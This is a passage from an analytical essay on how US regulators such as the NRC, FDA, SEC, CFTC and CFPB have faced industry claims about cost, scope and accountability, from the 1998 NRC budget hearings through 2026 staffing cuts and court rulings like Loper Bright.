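French reactors are much more alike than American ones, so an inspector who knows one French reactor knows many others. The American system therefore probably needed more regulators per reactor, though nobody at the hearing could say how many more. Jackson did not have a corrected figure with her when Allard asked for one. The NRC (1999) later reviewed the comparison with its French, Japanese and British counterparts.

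Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the hearing, gave two examples of delay. The NRC had taken four and a half years to approve the transfer of the Vogtle plant's license between two subsidiaries of the same company, and a company that wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana had given up after seven years and $30 million. Firing inspectors would not have shortened either case. Jackson said that the Vogtle case involved accusations of serious wrongdoing by senior executives, and another commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to hold a courtroom-style hearing on any enrichment plant.

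The NRC was not delaying any new reactors in 1998, because no utility had applied to build one. Steven Fetter of the credit rating agency Fitch told the senators that investors would not seriously consider new plants until the government had somewhere to put the waste. The NRC did have license renewals to review, and it promised to finish the first ones within 30 to 36 months. It renewed the first license, for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, in March 2000, less than two years after the application, so it could evidently speed up its reviews without losing a quarter of its staff.

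Congress did not make the full cut, but both chambers voted the NRC less than the $488.6 million it had requested. The agency's *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues* (1998) puts the Senate's figure at $470.8 million and the House's at $467.5 million. Even the Senate's figure was 3.6 percent below the request, and Jackson expected to cut back reactor inspection, safety research and support staff. The NRC's 1998 budget was already the lowest in its history after inflation, and its research budget had fallen by about 80 percent in 17 years.

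### Rules that did not match the risk

The industry's best argument was about how inspectors spent their time. Citations for the least serious class of violation had tripled in three years. McGaffigan said the NRC needed to stop citing plants for things like leaving books where they could be a hazard in an earthquake. Jackson conceded that the agency might have accidentally set the threshold for citations too low while trying to make its inspectors more consistent. Colvin complained that the NRC would let a plant run with known defects it considered minor, but not let it restart with the same defects after an unrelated shutdown.

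The problems companies complained about cost them far more than the fees did. At the NRC's recent full rate of $318 an hour, cutting 600 hours of inspection a year saves a plant about $190,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling its power at $30 per megawatt-hour loses $720,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. One chief executive told Fetter that under the existing system every nuclear plant in the country was "10 minutes away from being off line for a year or two". Utilities were also about to face competition. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a report by Congress's auditors, cited an estimate that as many as 26 plant sites could close because their power cost more than the market would pay.

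The remedy was to regulate according to risk. Engineers estimate how often each accident might start and how likely each safeguard is to fail, then multiply the figures. Suppose a pipe leaks once in ten years, and the main pump and its backup each fail to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of damage to the reactor core is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 per year. A broken backup pump raises that chance to 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, while a misplaced book doesn't change it, so an inspector should focus on the pump.

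Lochbaum objected that the method assumes the plant matches its drawings. If the backup pump has been broken for 13 years and nobody knows, the engineers will still calculate a risk of one in 100,000 when the true risk is a hundred times higher. He wanted owners to fix their records before the NRC relied on their risk estimates.

The critics mostly agreed, though, on the need for clearer standards. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits for Congress, thought the NRC was too lenient. The owners of the Salem plant in New Jersey had to fix 43 problems before restarting it, and the NRC had known about 38 of them before the plant shut down. But the GAO, like the industry, also blamed vague criteria. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had found ten plants that were missing from the NRC's "watch list" of troubled plants, even though their indicators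 resembled those of plants on the list. The GAO's witness told the senators that the industry also wanted clear expectations and penalties.

In April 2000 the NRC replaced the watch list and its old grading system with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it still uses. Utilities report numerical indicators, and inspectors carry out a minimum program at every plant and do more where performance slips. The NRC gives each finding a color according to how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million and red more than one in ten thousand, with white and yellow in between. The pressure of 1998 sped up a reform that the NRC had already started and that its harshest safety critics also wanted in some form. The GAO is still not satisfied with the result. Its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) listed better risk-informed decision-making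 among the areas that needed the NRC's prompt attention.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks at Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Ohio, found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure water.

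The NRC had come close to catching the problem. In August 2001, after similar cracks had appeared at other plants, it asked the most vulnerable ones to inspect their vessel lids by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

The NRC's own task force reported in September 2002 that the agency had failed to learn from similar leaks elsewhere or to put together information it already had. It also found that inspection posts had stood vacant and that regional managers had been busy with other plants in worse trouble. That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant run largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected that conclusion and defended the decision as a judgment about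 safety.

The GAO published its own report in May 2004, which the U.S. Senate reprinted in a hearing record that year. It found that inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the vessel lid and in clogged air monitors. They did not know what it could mean, so they did not fully report it to colleagues who might have. The NRC also believed that FirstEnergy was a good operator. Its staff had no guidance for deciding on a shutdown, so they used guidance meant for license changes. The risk estimate they used was too low, yet it still exceeded the level of risk the NRC normally accepts.

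Most of the evidence suggests that the 1998 cuts were not to blame for the NRC's oversight failure at Davis-Besse. By June 2001 the NRC had reduced the inspectors at each site from one more than the number of reactors to one per reactor. But Public Citizen, which opposed the change, noted that plants with one reactor, such as Davis-Besse, would keep two inspectors. The shortage of inspectors also began before the budget fight. In an NRC (1997) staff paper, managers reported that vacancies for inspectors based at plants already exceeded the supply of qualified candidates, and that they were sending people to plants before they had finished their training. The GAO's account is mainly about what inspectors knew, which more staff would not necessarily have changed. FirstEnergy also gave the NRC false information about its past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

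The cuts may still have contributed a little, since the NRC had said they would reduce its inspection program, but political pressure could have mattered more. For years senators and executives had told NRC staff that they imposed unnecessary costs, and in 2001 those staff gave a company extra time to run a dangerous plant. This explanation fits the inspector general's finding, but it's an inference about the staff's attitudes, and they may have believed the plant was safe.

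### Fee limits and deadlines

The argument returned when the NRC grew again. In the 2000s it hired staff to review a wave of proposed reactors, but utilities built few of them. Cama (2015), in *Nuclear Regulators To Downsize Agency*, reported that the NRC had approved staff reductions under pressure from the nuclear industry and the Republicans who controlled Congress. They had a point, because no new reactor had come into service that century and very few were in prospect.

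Congress then limited the fees. Under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, the annual fee for each operating reactor should not rise above its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. Because the limit applies to each reactor, the most the NRC can collect falls whenever one closes. If 100 reactors pay at most $5 million each, the NRC can collect $500 million. If ten close, it can collect $450 million, even though it needs much the same rules and research for the other 90.

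Meanwhile, the industry association NEI examined the NRC's data on past applications in *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?* and concluded that reviews were not getting quicker or cheaper with experience. That is a reasonable complaint, since an agency should need less time to review its tenth renewal than its first.

The ADVANCE Act, which Joe Biden signed in July 2024 with support from both parties, gave the NRC some of what it needed to work faster by allowing it to hire people directly, pay them more and give bonuses. It also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. According to the NRC, the act reduced the hourly fee that developers of advanced reactors pay for a review from $318 to $148. A review that takes 10,000 staff hours therefore costs the developer $1.48 million instead of $3.18 million, and Congress has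 to cover the other $1.7 million.

In May 2025 Donald Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within 12. To enforce the deadlines, he told the agency to cap what it charged for each review, so that it would lose money on any that ran over. He also gave it 18 months to rewrite its rules and directed it to cut staff, with a possible exception for new reactor licensing. The FDA, by contrast, had received money to hire reviewers along with its deadlines.

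ProPublica reported that leaders of many nuclear companies saw drafts of Trump's nuclear orders and could suggest edits. That is good evidence that the companies helped write the policy, though it doesn't show which passages they wanted. Three of the companies had sued the NRC to escape its authority over small reactors. The administration also had its own reasons for the orders, mainly that it wanted more electricity for data centers.

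President Trump also took closer control of the commission. In June 2025 he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), the administration required the NRC to send draft rules to the White House for review, and Trump later replaced the commission's chairman. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) lists reforming regulation while protecting its integrity first among the challenges for fiscal 2026.

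### Who left the NRC

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026. The Senate subcommittee wanted to cut roughly the same number from reactor oversight in 1998, but the recent losses came from across the agency and Congress never voted on them. Other counts cover different periods but show losses of similar size. Commissioner Bradley Crowell gave senators his own figures in May 2026, reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

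| Count | Period | Left | Joined | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | January 2025 to February 2026 | 443 | 57 | 386 |
| Commissioner Crowell | 16 months to May 2026 | 510 | 59 | 451 |
| GAO | July 2024 to June 2026 | not given | not given | about 500 |

Most of the departures were voluntary retirements, according to the GAO, and the NRC has long had trouble keeping staff whom the industry can pay more. But the NRC shrank mostly because it hired fewer people. ProPublica found that it hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration and fewer than 60 in the following year. If hiring had continued at the earlier rate, the 443 departures would have reduced the staff by only about 90. The NRC told Congress in 2025 that it was under a hiring freeze. By July 2026 it had used the ADVANCE Act to pay bonuses to 18 people but had not used its new powers to hire directly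 or raise pay.

The people who left were disproportionately those hardest to replace. ProPublica reported that losses were especially heavy among staff with ten or more years' experience and in the reactor and nuclear materials safety teams. The NRC's top lawyer resigned and was replaced by an oil and gas lawyer who had worked on staff cuts at the Energy Department. Mirela Gavrilas, the senior career official, retired after being shut out of decisions, according to a person familiar with her departure. Her former deputy, Scott Morris, retired in May 2025 after more than 32 years. Morris voted for Trump twice and supports deregulation, but he has criticized the administration's interference.

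Supporters of the changes think the alarm is excessive. Brett Rampal, of the consultancy Veriten, told ProPublica that the NRC had been "frozen in time". Others pointed to rules that make little sense for new designs, such as fence height requirements for reactors that developers plan to bury. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear nonprofit, also wants faster approvals, but she worries that the NRC has lost its independence and that the industry will lose public support if people stop trusting its regulator.

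### Whether fewer people did the reviews faster

The NRC has reported shorter reviews over the same period in which it lost these staff. In March 2026 it announced that it was working to a 12-month timeline on the first applications for a second license renewal to fall under the executive order (NRC, 2026). It had also completed the environmental review of a nuclear fuel factory with 40 percent fewer resources. If these gains come purely from efficiency, the critics of 1998 were right in principle and the agency had people to spare.

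If a fifth fewer people finish a review in 12 months instead of 18, they use 0.8 × 12/18, or 53 percent, of the original staff time. The 47 percent difference may be because reviewers worked more efficiently, the application was simpler, or the NRC asked for less or moved people over from other work.

Some of the gain is real efficiency. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits better management, parallel reviews and the way the NRC involved its advisory committee of outside experts for shortening construction permit schedules by up to eight months. The agency could have made these changes with any number of staff. AI tools may also be helping. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that they were shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

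Simpler applications also explain some of the shorter review times. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build a test reactor called Hermes in Tennessee and waited about 26 months for its construction permit. It then applied to build two more reactors of nearly the same design next door, and the second permit took about 16 months. The NRC granted it in November 2024, six months before the executive order and while the agency was still hiring. Second license renewals have a similar advantage, because the NRC has already examined each plant at least once.

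For renewals, though, the NRC has also been asking for less. *Sacrifice environment for faster relicensing?*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes a trade journal's report that the staff planned to "narrow the focus" of safety and environmental reviews to cut them from 18 months to 12. The advisory committee now looks only at novel or noteworthy issues. The agency also plans to reuse safety data from the Energy and Defense Departments, though some senators were skeptical, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). Narrower reviews are not necessarily worse, since much of what the NRC dropped may have been as minor as the misplaced books. But a narrower review will finish sooner whoever does it, so the shorter time is weak evidence of how many staff the agency needs.

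Meanwhile, the NRC has been shifting effort away from oversight. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, describes plans for a separate office to license advanced reactors alongside cuts to safety and security inspections. One draft rule would reduce the time inspectors spend on emergency preparedness by 56 percent, according to CNN reporting cited by ProPublica. The NRC's lawyers also withdrew from a licensing hearing, citing "limited resources". The judge said this had not happened in more than 20 years. The shift suits developers with pending applications, but the president directly ordered it.

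The timing also complicates the claim. A review that finished early in 2026 would typically have begun in 2024 or 2025, when many of the staff who have since left were still at the agency. If losing them slows the agency, the delay will appear in later applications, and the NRC expects more than two dozen from developers of small and advanced reactors in the coming years. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026) budget hearing in May, one senator praised the effort to make the NRC work "smarter, faster and cheaper", but added that the most consequential work was still to come. Commissioners at the same hearing said they were worried about losing staff while the workload grew.

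The effect of staffing will now be even harder to separate from the effect of the rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Once applicants use the new rules, comparing their review times with the old ones will mostly measure the change in the rules. A fairer test would compare the staff hours the NRC spends on similar applications and count the safety problems found after approval. That count will take a long time, because problems can go unnoticed for years, as the acid damage to the reactor lid at Davis-Besse did.

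## The claim that the regulator has exceeded its remit

An agency cannot regulate a product it has no legal authority over, however many people it employs. A company that wins an argument about scope therefore no longer has to deal with the agency's review times, fees or inspectors.

Companies that make this claim usually point to an old statute. They argue that its words do not clearly cover the new product and that the legislators who wrote it could not have had the product in mind, so the regulator must stay out until the legislature decides. The point about foresight is weak, because legislators use general words like "drug" when they can't list things nobody has invented, and no one thinks the FDA may regulate only the medicines that existed in 1938. The argument is stronger when the product is of a different kind from anything the legislators were dealing with, or when the agency itself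 used to deny that it had authority.

Companies can make this argument in court and ask a judge to throw out the regulator's rule. They can also ask Congress to exempt the product or assign it to a different agency. A lawsuit is usually quicker than a statute, but Congress can reverse the result.

### Cigarettes

The law that the FDA enforces defines a drug partly as an article intended to affect the structure or function of the body. In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine fits this definition and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The agency then restricted the sale and advertising of tobacco to minors, and the companies' challenge reached the Supreme Court. According to the transcript of *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, the government's lawyer told the justices that nicotine is highly addictive and also a sedative, a stimulant and an appetite suppressant, and that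 the manufacturers knew this.

The companies won in March 2000 by five votes to four, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, wrote for the majority that the FDA had expressly denied having any such authority since its inception. She reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them, because it may not leave an unsafe device on the market and had itself found cigarettes extremely dangerous. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. She concluded that Congress could not have given the FDA so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion."

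Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, made the stronger argument about the statute's wording, since nicotine plainly affects the body and the companies knew that people smoked for it. He thought the FDA could reasonably decline to ban cigarettes if a ban would push addicted smokers toward a black market. The majority's best evidence was that the FDA had repeatedly denied having authority over tobacco.

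For the next nine years the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, but other bodies dealt with part of the risk. The states' 1998 settlement with the companies restricted advertising, and prices rose. Surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that smoking among high school students fell from about 35 percent in 1999 to about 20 percent in 2009. But the FDA could do nothing about "light" cigarettes, even after a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had used the label to mislead smokers about the danger.

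Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The new law prohibited the "light" label. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright, which removed the contradiction that had decided the case. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while its smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead. This fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them.

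### Who wins when the statute is unclear

In 2000, judges reviewed an agency's reading of its own statute under a test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). If the statute was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading the agency gave it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case in which herring companies objected to a rule that made them pay for the federal observers on their boats, although the fisheries law didn't say they had to. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to the agency's view, especially if it is old and consistent, but they don't have to defer to it.

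The major questions doctrine is harder on regulators. An agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it, not just that the statute can plausibly be read that way. The doctrine grew partly out of O'Connor's opinion, and the Court first relied on it by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about carbon emissions from power plants.

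| What the statute's text does | Under *Chevron* (1984–2024) | Under *Loper Bright* | Under the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly covers the product | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| Could be read either way | Regulator wins if its reading is reasonable | Regulator wins if the judge finds its reading the best one | Regulator loses |
| Clearly excludes the product | Regulator loses | Regulator loses | Regulator loses |

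Only the middle row changes, but most disputes about new technology fall in that row. The majority in the tobacco case had to hold that Congress had clearly excluded tobacco. A company with the same case today could argue only that the text is unclear and the question is major.

Supporters of the major questions doctrine say that elected legislators should make the big decisions, and that an agency which suddenly finds a huge new power in an old law is probably misreading it. Critics reply that Congress often chooses broad words on purpose, so it won't have to pass a new law for each new product. Most bills need 60 of 100 senators to get past a filibuster, so whoever loses in court may wait years for a new statute, and the doctrine puts that burden on the regulator. The doctrine also leaves regulators unsure when it applies, because the Court has never said how much money or controversy makes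 a question major.

*Loper Bright* has limits that help regulators. When a statute expressly leaves a decision to the agency, the judge checks only that the agency stayed within the bounds Congress set and reasoned properly. The Court also said that earlier rulings under *Chevron* still stand.

### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

A hospital laboratory that wants to test for a rare mutation can buy a manufacturer's kit or develop its own test. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* describes a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, creates and uses. Doctors send the laboratory specimens and get back results. The FDA reviews manufacturers' kits as medical devices. For decades it said it could also regulate laboratories' own tests, but mostly chose not to.

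In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out that leniency. The agency estimated that the rule would affect about 80,000 existing tests. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, sued within weeks, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, followed in August. JD Supra's *Texas Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule* quotes the society calling the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab."

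On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan in Texas struck down the FDA's entire rule on laboratory developed tests. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) reports that he cited *Loper Bright*. *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, from the trade group ACLA, emphasizes his finding that testing is a professional service, not a device. The devices listed in the statute are objects, such as instruments, implants and reagents, while a test result depends on the work and judgment of laboratory staff. Congress had also passed a separate law for laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and put the agency that runs Medicare in charge of it.

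The FDA's best reply was that laboratory-made tests use the same kinds of instruments and reagents as kits, and that a wrong result from either harms a patient just as much. It also had evidence of what happens without review. When it examined the first 125 requests from laboratories for emergency authorization of their own COVID-19 tests, it found problems with the design or validation of 82 of them. But the pandemic also gave the laboratories their best example. In February 2020, when the government's own test kits were faulty, the FDA's authorization requirement kept laboratories from using theirs. The FDA relented at the end of the month, after the virus had spread for weeks with very little testing.

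The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation. Medicare's inspectors still check whether a laboratory measures accurately, but they do not check clinical validity, which is whether the thing measured indicates the disease. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, sold its own laboratory-developed tests. Medicare's inspectors caught its failures only after it had been testing patients for about two years and a former employee had complained to the authorities.

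It will be hard to find out whether patients have been worse off since the ruling. Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust* points out that the judge ruled just weeks before the rule's first deadline. From that date, laboratories would have had to report serious errors to the FDA. The ruling therefore stopped the agency from collecting evidence that might have shown whether it needed the authority.

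### Small reactors

Last Energy, a company that wants to mass-produce 20-megawatt reactors, and the states of Texas and Utah sued the NRC on December 30, 2024, in the same federal district court that struck down the laboratory rule. *Pending Lawsuit Could Unleash American Energy Innovation and Lower Your Power Bills* (Ropp, 2025), an article from a South Carolina advocacy group that favors the suit, reports that Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and other reactor companies had joined by the following September.

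The plaintiffs have a serious argument about the text of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act requires a license for a "utilization facility", which it defines as equipment that uses enough nuclear material to matter for national defense, or uses it in a way that affects public health and safety. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor wrote a rule that counted practically every reactor, whatever its size. The plaintiffs say that if the definition has a threshold, a small enough and safe enough reactor must fall below it. In the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025), Last Energy says its reactor sits inside a sealed container with steel walls twelve inches thick and has "no credible mode of radioactive release". A spokesperson told Nuclear News, in *Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation* (2025), that the case would decide when a reactor is "so safe that it is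 below concern for federal licensing".

The NRC can point to the same definition, because it covers equipment "determined by rule of the Commission" to meet those conditions. That looks like the kind of express grant of authority that judges must respect under *Loper Bright*. The companies can answer that the commission never applied the test Congress set, since its rule covers reactors regardless of what each could do. The agency's practical case is stronger, because somebody has to check that a release really is impossible, and the owners of Davis-Besse also believed their reactor was safe.

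A win might not help the industry. According to Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, states would probably take over regulating the reactors that the NRC lost, an outcome many in the industry fear. A company selling one design in 20 states might need 20 approvals instead of one, mostly from states with no reactor engineers on staff.

The two sides began settlement talks in 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025) reports that the judge suspended the case until September 29 after they said they had found possible ways to resolve it. By then the president had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, so the companies had less need of a ruling.

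Three companies in the suit also had a way to build test reactors without an NRC license. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose Last Energy, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission for a program in which the department itself authorizes test reactors, though the NRC would still have to license commercial ones. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it was both promoting nuclear power and policing it. The Energy Department inherited the job of promotion, so the department overseeing the risk from these test reactors also has a stake in seeing them built.

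### Medical software

Makers of medical software got their exemption from Congress. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration, fitness and patient records. The most disputed category is clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors. It escapes FDA regulation if it meets four conditions:

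- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to one.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The news site STAT reported in 2017 that IBM, which was selling medical advice software called Watson, was among the companies that lobbied for an exemption. The best argument for the exemption is that software that shows its reasoning resembles a textbook, and the FDA does not approve textbooks. Developers also update software far more often than manufacturers change a pacemaker, and reviewing each update would be slow and costly.

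The FDA's strongest argument concerns the fourth condition. A doctor with a few minutes per patient may follow a recommendation without checking it, even if the software makes checking possible. In its 2022 guidance the agency therefore read the exemption narrowly and did not extend it to software that warns of urgent conditions, where the doctor has no time to review the recommendation. In 2023 a coalition of developers petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it had added limits Congress never wrote. *Loper Bright* strengthens their position, since a judge would no longer have to accept the FDA's reading.

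Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed the program. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The lack of review had allowed a weak product to spread, and academics with access to hospital records found the problem.

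The exemption also contains a safeguard that the court rulings lack. The FDA can bring some kinds of exempt software, including decision support, back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. But the agency needs evidence to make that finding, and nobody has to submit these products to it.

### Moving crypto to a smaller agency

American securities law covers "investment contracts" as well as stocks. In 1946 the Supreme Court defined an investment contract as putting money into a common enterprise and expecting profits from other people's efforts. Under Joe Biden the SEC argued that most crypto tokens meet that definition, and it sued several exchanges for trading them without registering. Under Donald Trump it dropped many of those cases.

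The industry wants Congress to settle the matter. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would give most of the oversight of crypto to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics say the companies prefer the CFTC because it is small and will examine them less closely, but executives deny this.

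| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in fiscal 2024 | Over 5,000 | 708 |
| Most recent staff count | Over 4,000 | 556 |
| Staff requested for fiscal 2027 | 4,177 | 650 |
| Annual budget | $2.1 billion | About $365 million |

The staff and budget figures come mainly from Roll Call's *Lawmakers seek to boost CFTC budget to take on crypto oversight* (2026) and Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff*. The SEC has roughly seven times as many staff as the CFTC, although both agencies have shrunk. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) found that about 18 percent of SEC employees left in fiscal 2025, most of them with a payment the administration offered for leaving. That is around 900 people, more than the CFTC's whole staff.

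The CFTC's request for 2027 would add $45 million and 14 posts to the 2026 plan, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). But the agency had only 556 people at the end of fiscal 2025, so it would need to hire 94 to reach the requested 650, and it would still be smaller than in 2024. Liz Davis, a former CFTC enforcement lawyer, compared the job of writing crypto and prediction market rules to the one Congress gave the agency after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFTC also wants to charge user fees, but Bloomberg Government's *CFTC’s Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* reports that earlier fee proposals failed and that Congress is unlikely to approve a big increase.

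Some of the industry's record is evidence against the critics' view. *The facts speak* (2026), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, calls the CFTC's request sensible. A group that wanted a weak regulator would be unlikely to support a bigger one, but FIA mainly represents futures firms, which the CFTC already regulates, and not crypto companies as a whole.

Each side is right about different tokens. Bitcoin has no company behind it whose accounts investors could read, so the SEC's disclosure rules have little to apply to. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman and a former adviser to the industry, has called its past approach an attempt to fit a "square peg in a round hole" (Reed Smith, *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework*). Many other tokens raise money for a project run by an identifiable team, and their buyers need the same information as shareholders. Democrats worry that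 companies could escape the SEC by selling what amounts to stock as tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican and one of the bill's main backers, says it already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security" (Daodu 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*).

The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed to advance it, with all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill will die if it does not pass by January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Daodu thinks they are more likely to rewrite the bill than Congress is to pass it before the deadline. The 60-vote requirement works against the industry here because the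 companies are the ones that need a new statute.

Customers have already lost money because of the gap in authority. The CFTC can sue over fraud in the ordinary buying and selling of crypto commodities, but it can't inspect the exchanges' books or require them to register. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lobbied for a bill to put such trading under the CFTC, which looked afterwards like an attempt to choose a gentle regulator. LedgerX, an FTX subsidiary that the CFTC did license, still had its customers' money. The comparison is imperfect because LedgerX was much smaller and most of FTX's business was offshore, but it suggests that a small agency with clear authority can protect customers better than a large one whose authority is in dispute.

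The SEC is also narrowing its own scope. In August 2026 it proposed rules that would let crypto projects raise money under two new exemptions and give tokens a way to stop counting as part of an investment contract, according to Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). The rules would also override state registration requirements. Companies would get much of what they want without an act of Congress, but they still want a statute because a later commission could repeal the rules.

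## The claim that the regulator is unaccountable: the consumer finance bureau's funding

A regulator can have clear legal authority over an industry and still face the complaint that no elected official controls it. Lenders and their allies have said this about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since Congress created it in 2010. Their argument has three premises:

1. A body that writes binding rules and fines companies must answer to elected officials.
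2. It does so mainly through annual budget votes and through the president's power to fire its leaders.
3. The CFPB takes its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the law that created it let the president fire its director only for cause.

They conclude that Congress should vote on the bureau's budget every year, or that judges should strike down its funding.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. The second leaves out other controls that Congress has used. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each chamber can cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. Congress used the act in 2017 to cancel a CFPB rule that protected customers' right to join class actions, and in 2025 to cancel a limit on overdraft fees. The third premise was true until 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the president may fire the director for any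 reason.

The CFPB can keep operating without new funding legislation each year, whereas an agency that depends on annual appropriations would run out of money. The bureau's record doesn't support critics' fear that such an agency will spend whatever it likes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* finds that the bureau's growth between fiscal 2014 and 2024 was broadly comparable to that of larger financial regulators. Its budget did vary more from year to year, possibly because one director controls so much of it. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then the acting director, requested no money from the Federal Reserve and ran the bureau for a quarter on the bureau's own reserves.

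### Why Congress kept the bureau out of the annual budget

Supporters reply that Congress insulated the bureau to stop lenders from using its budget against it. They had in mind the recent case of the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies that Congress had chartered. The companies paid for OFHEO, but it could spend the money only after Congress approved the amount each year.

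In 2003 OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. According to its 2006 report, which drew on the company's internal records, Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to get Congress to cut OFHEO's appropriation until the agency had a new director. They also tried to prompt an inspector general's investigation of the examination. OFHEO had an obvious interest in giving this account, but few campaigns against a regulator's budget are so well documented. In 2006 Fannie Mae agreed to pay $400 million in penalties over its accounting.

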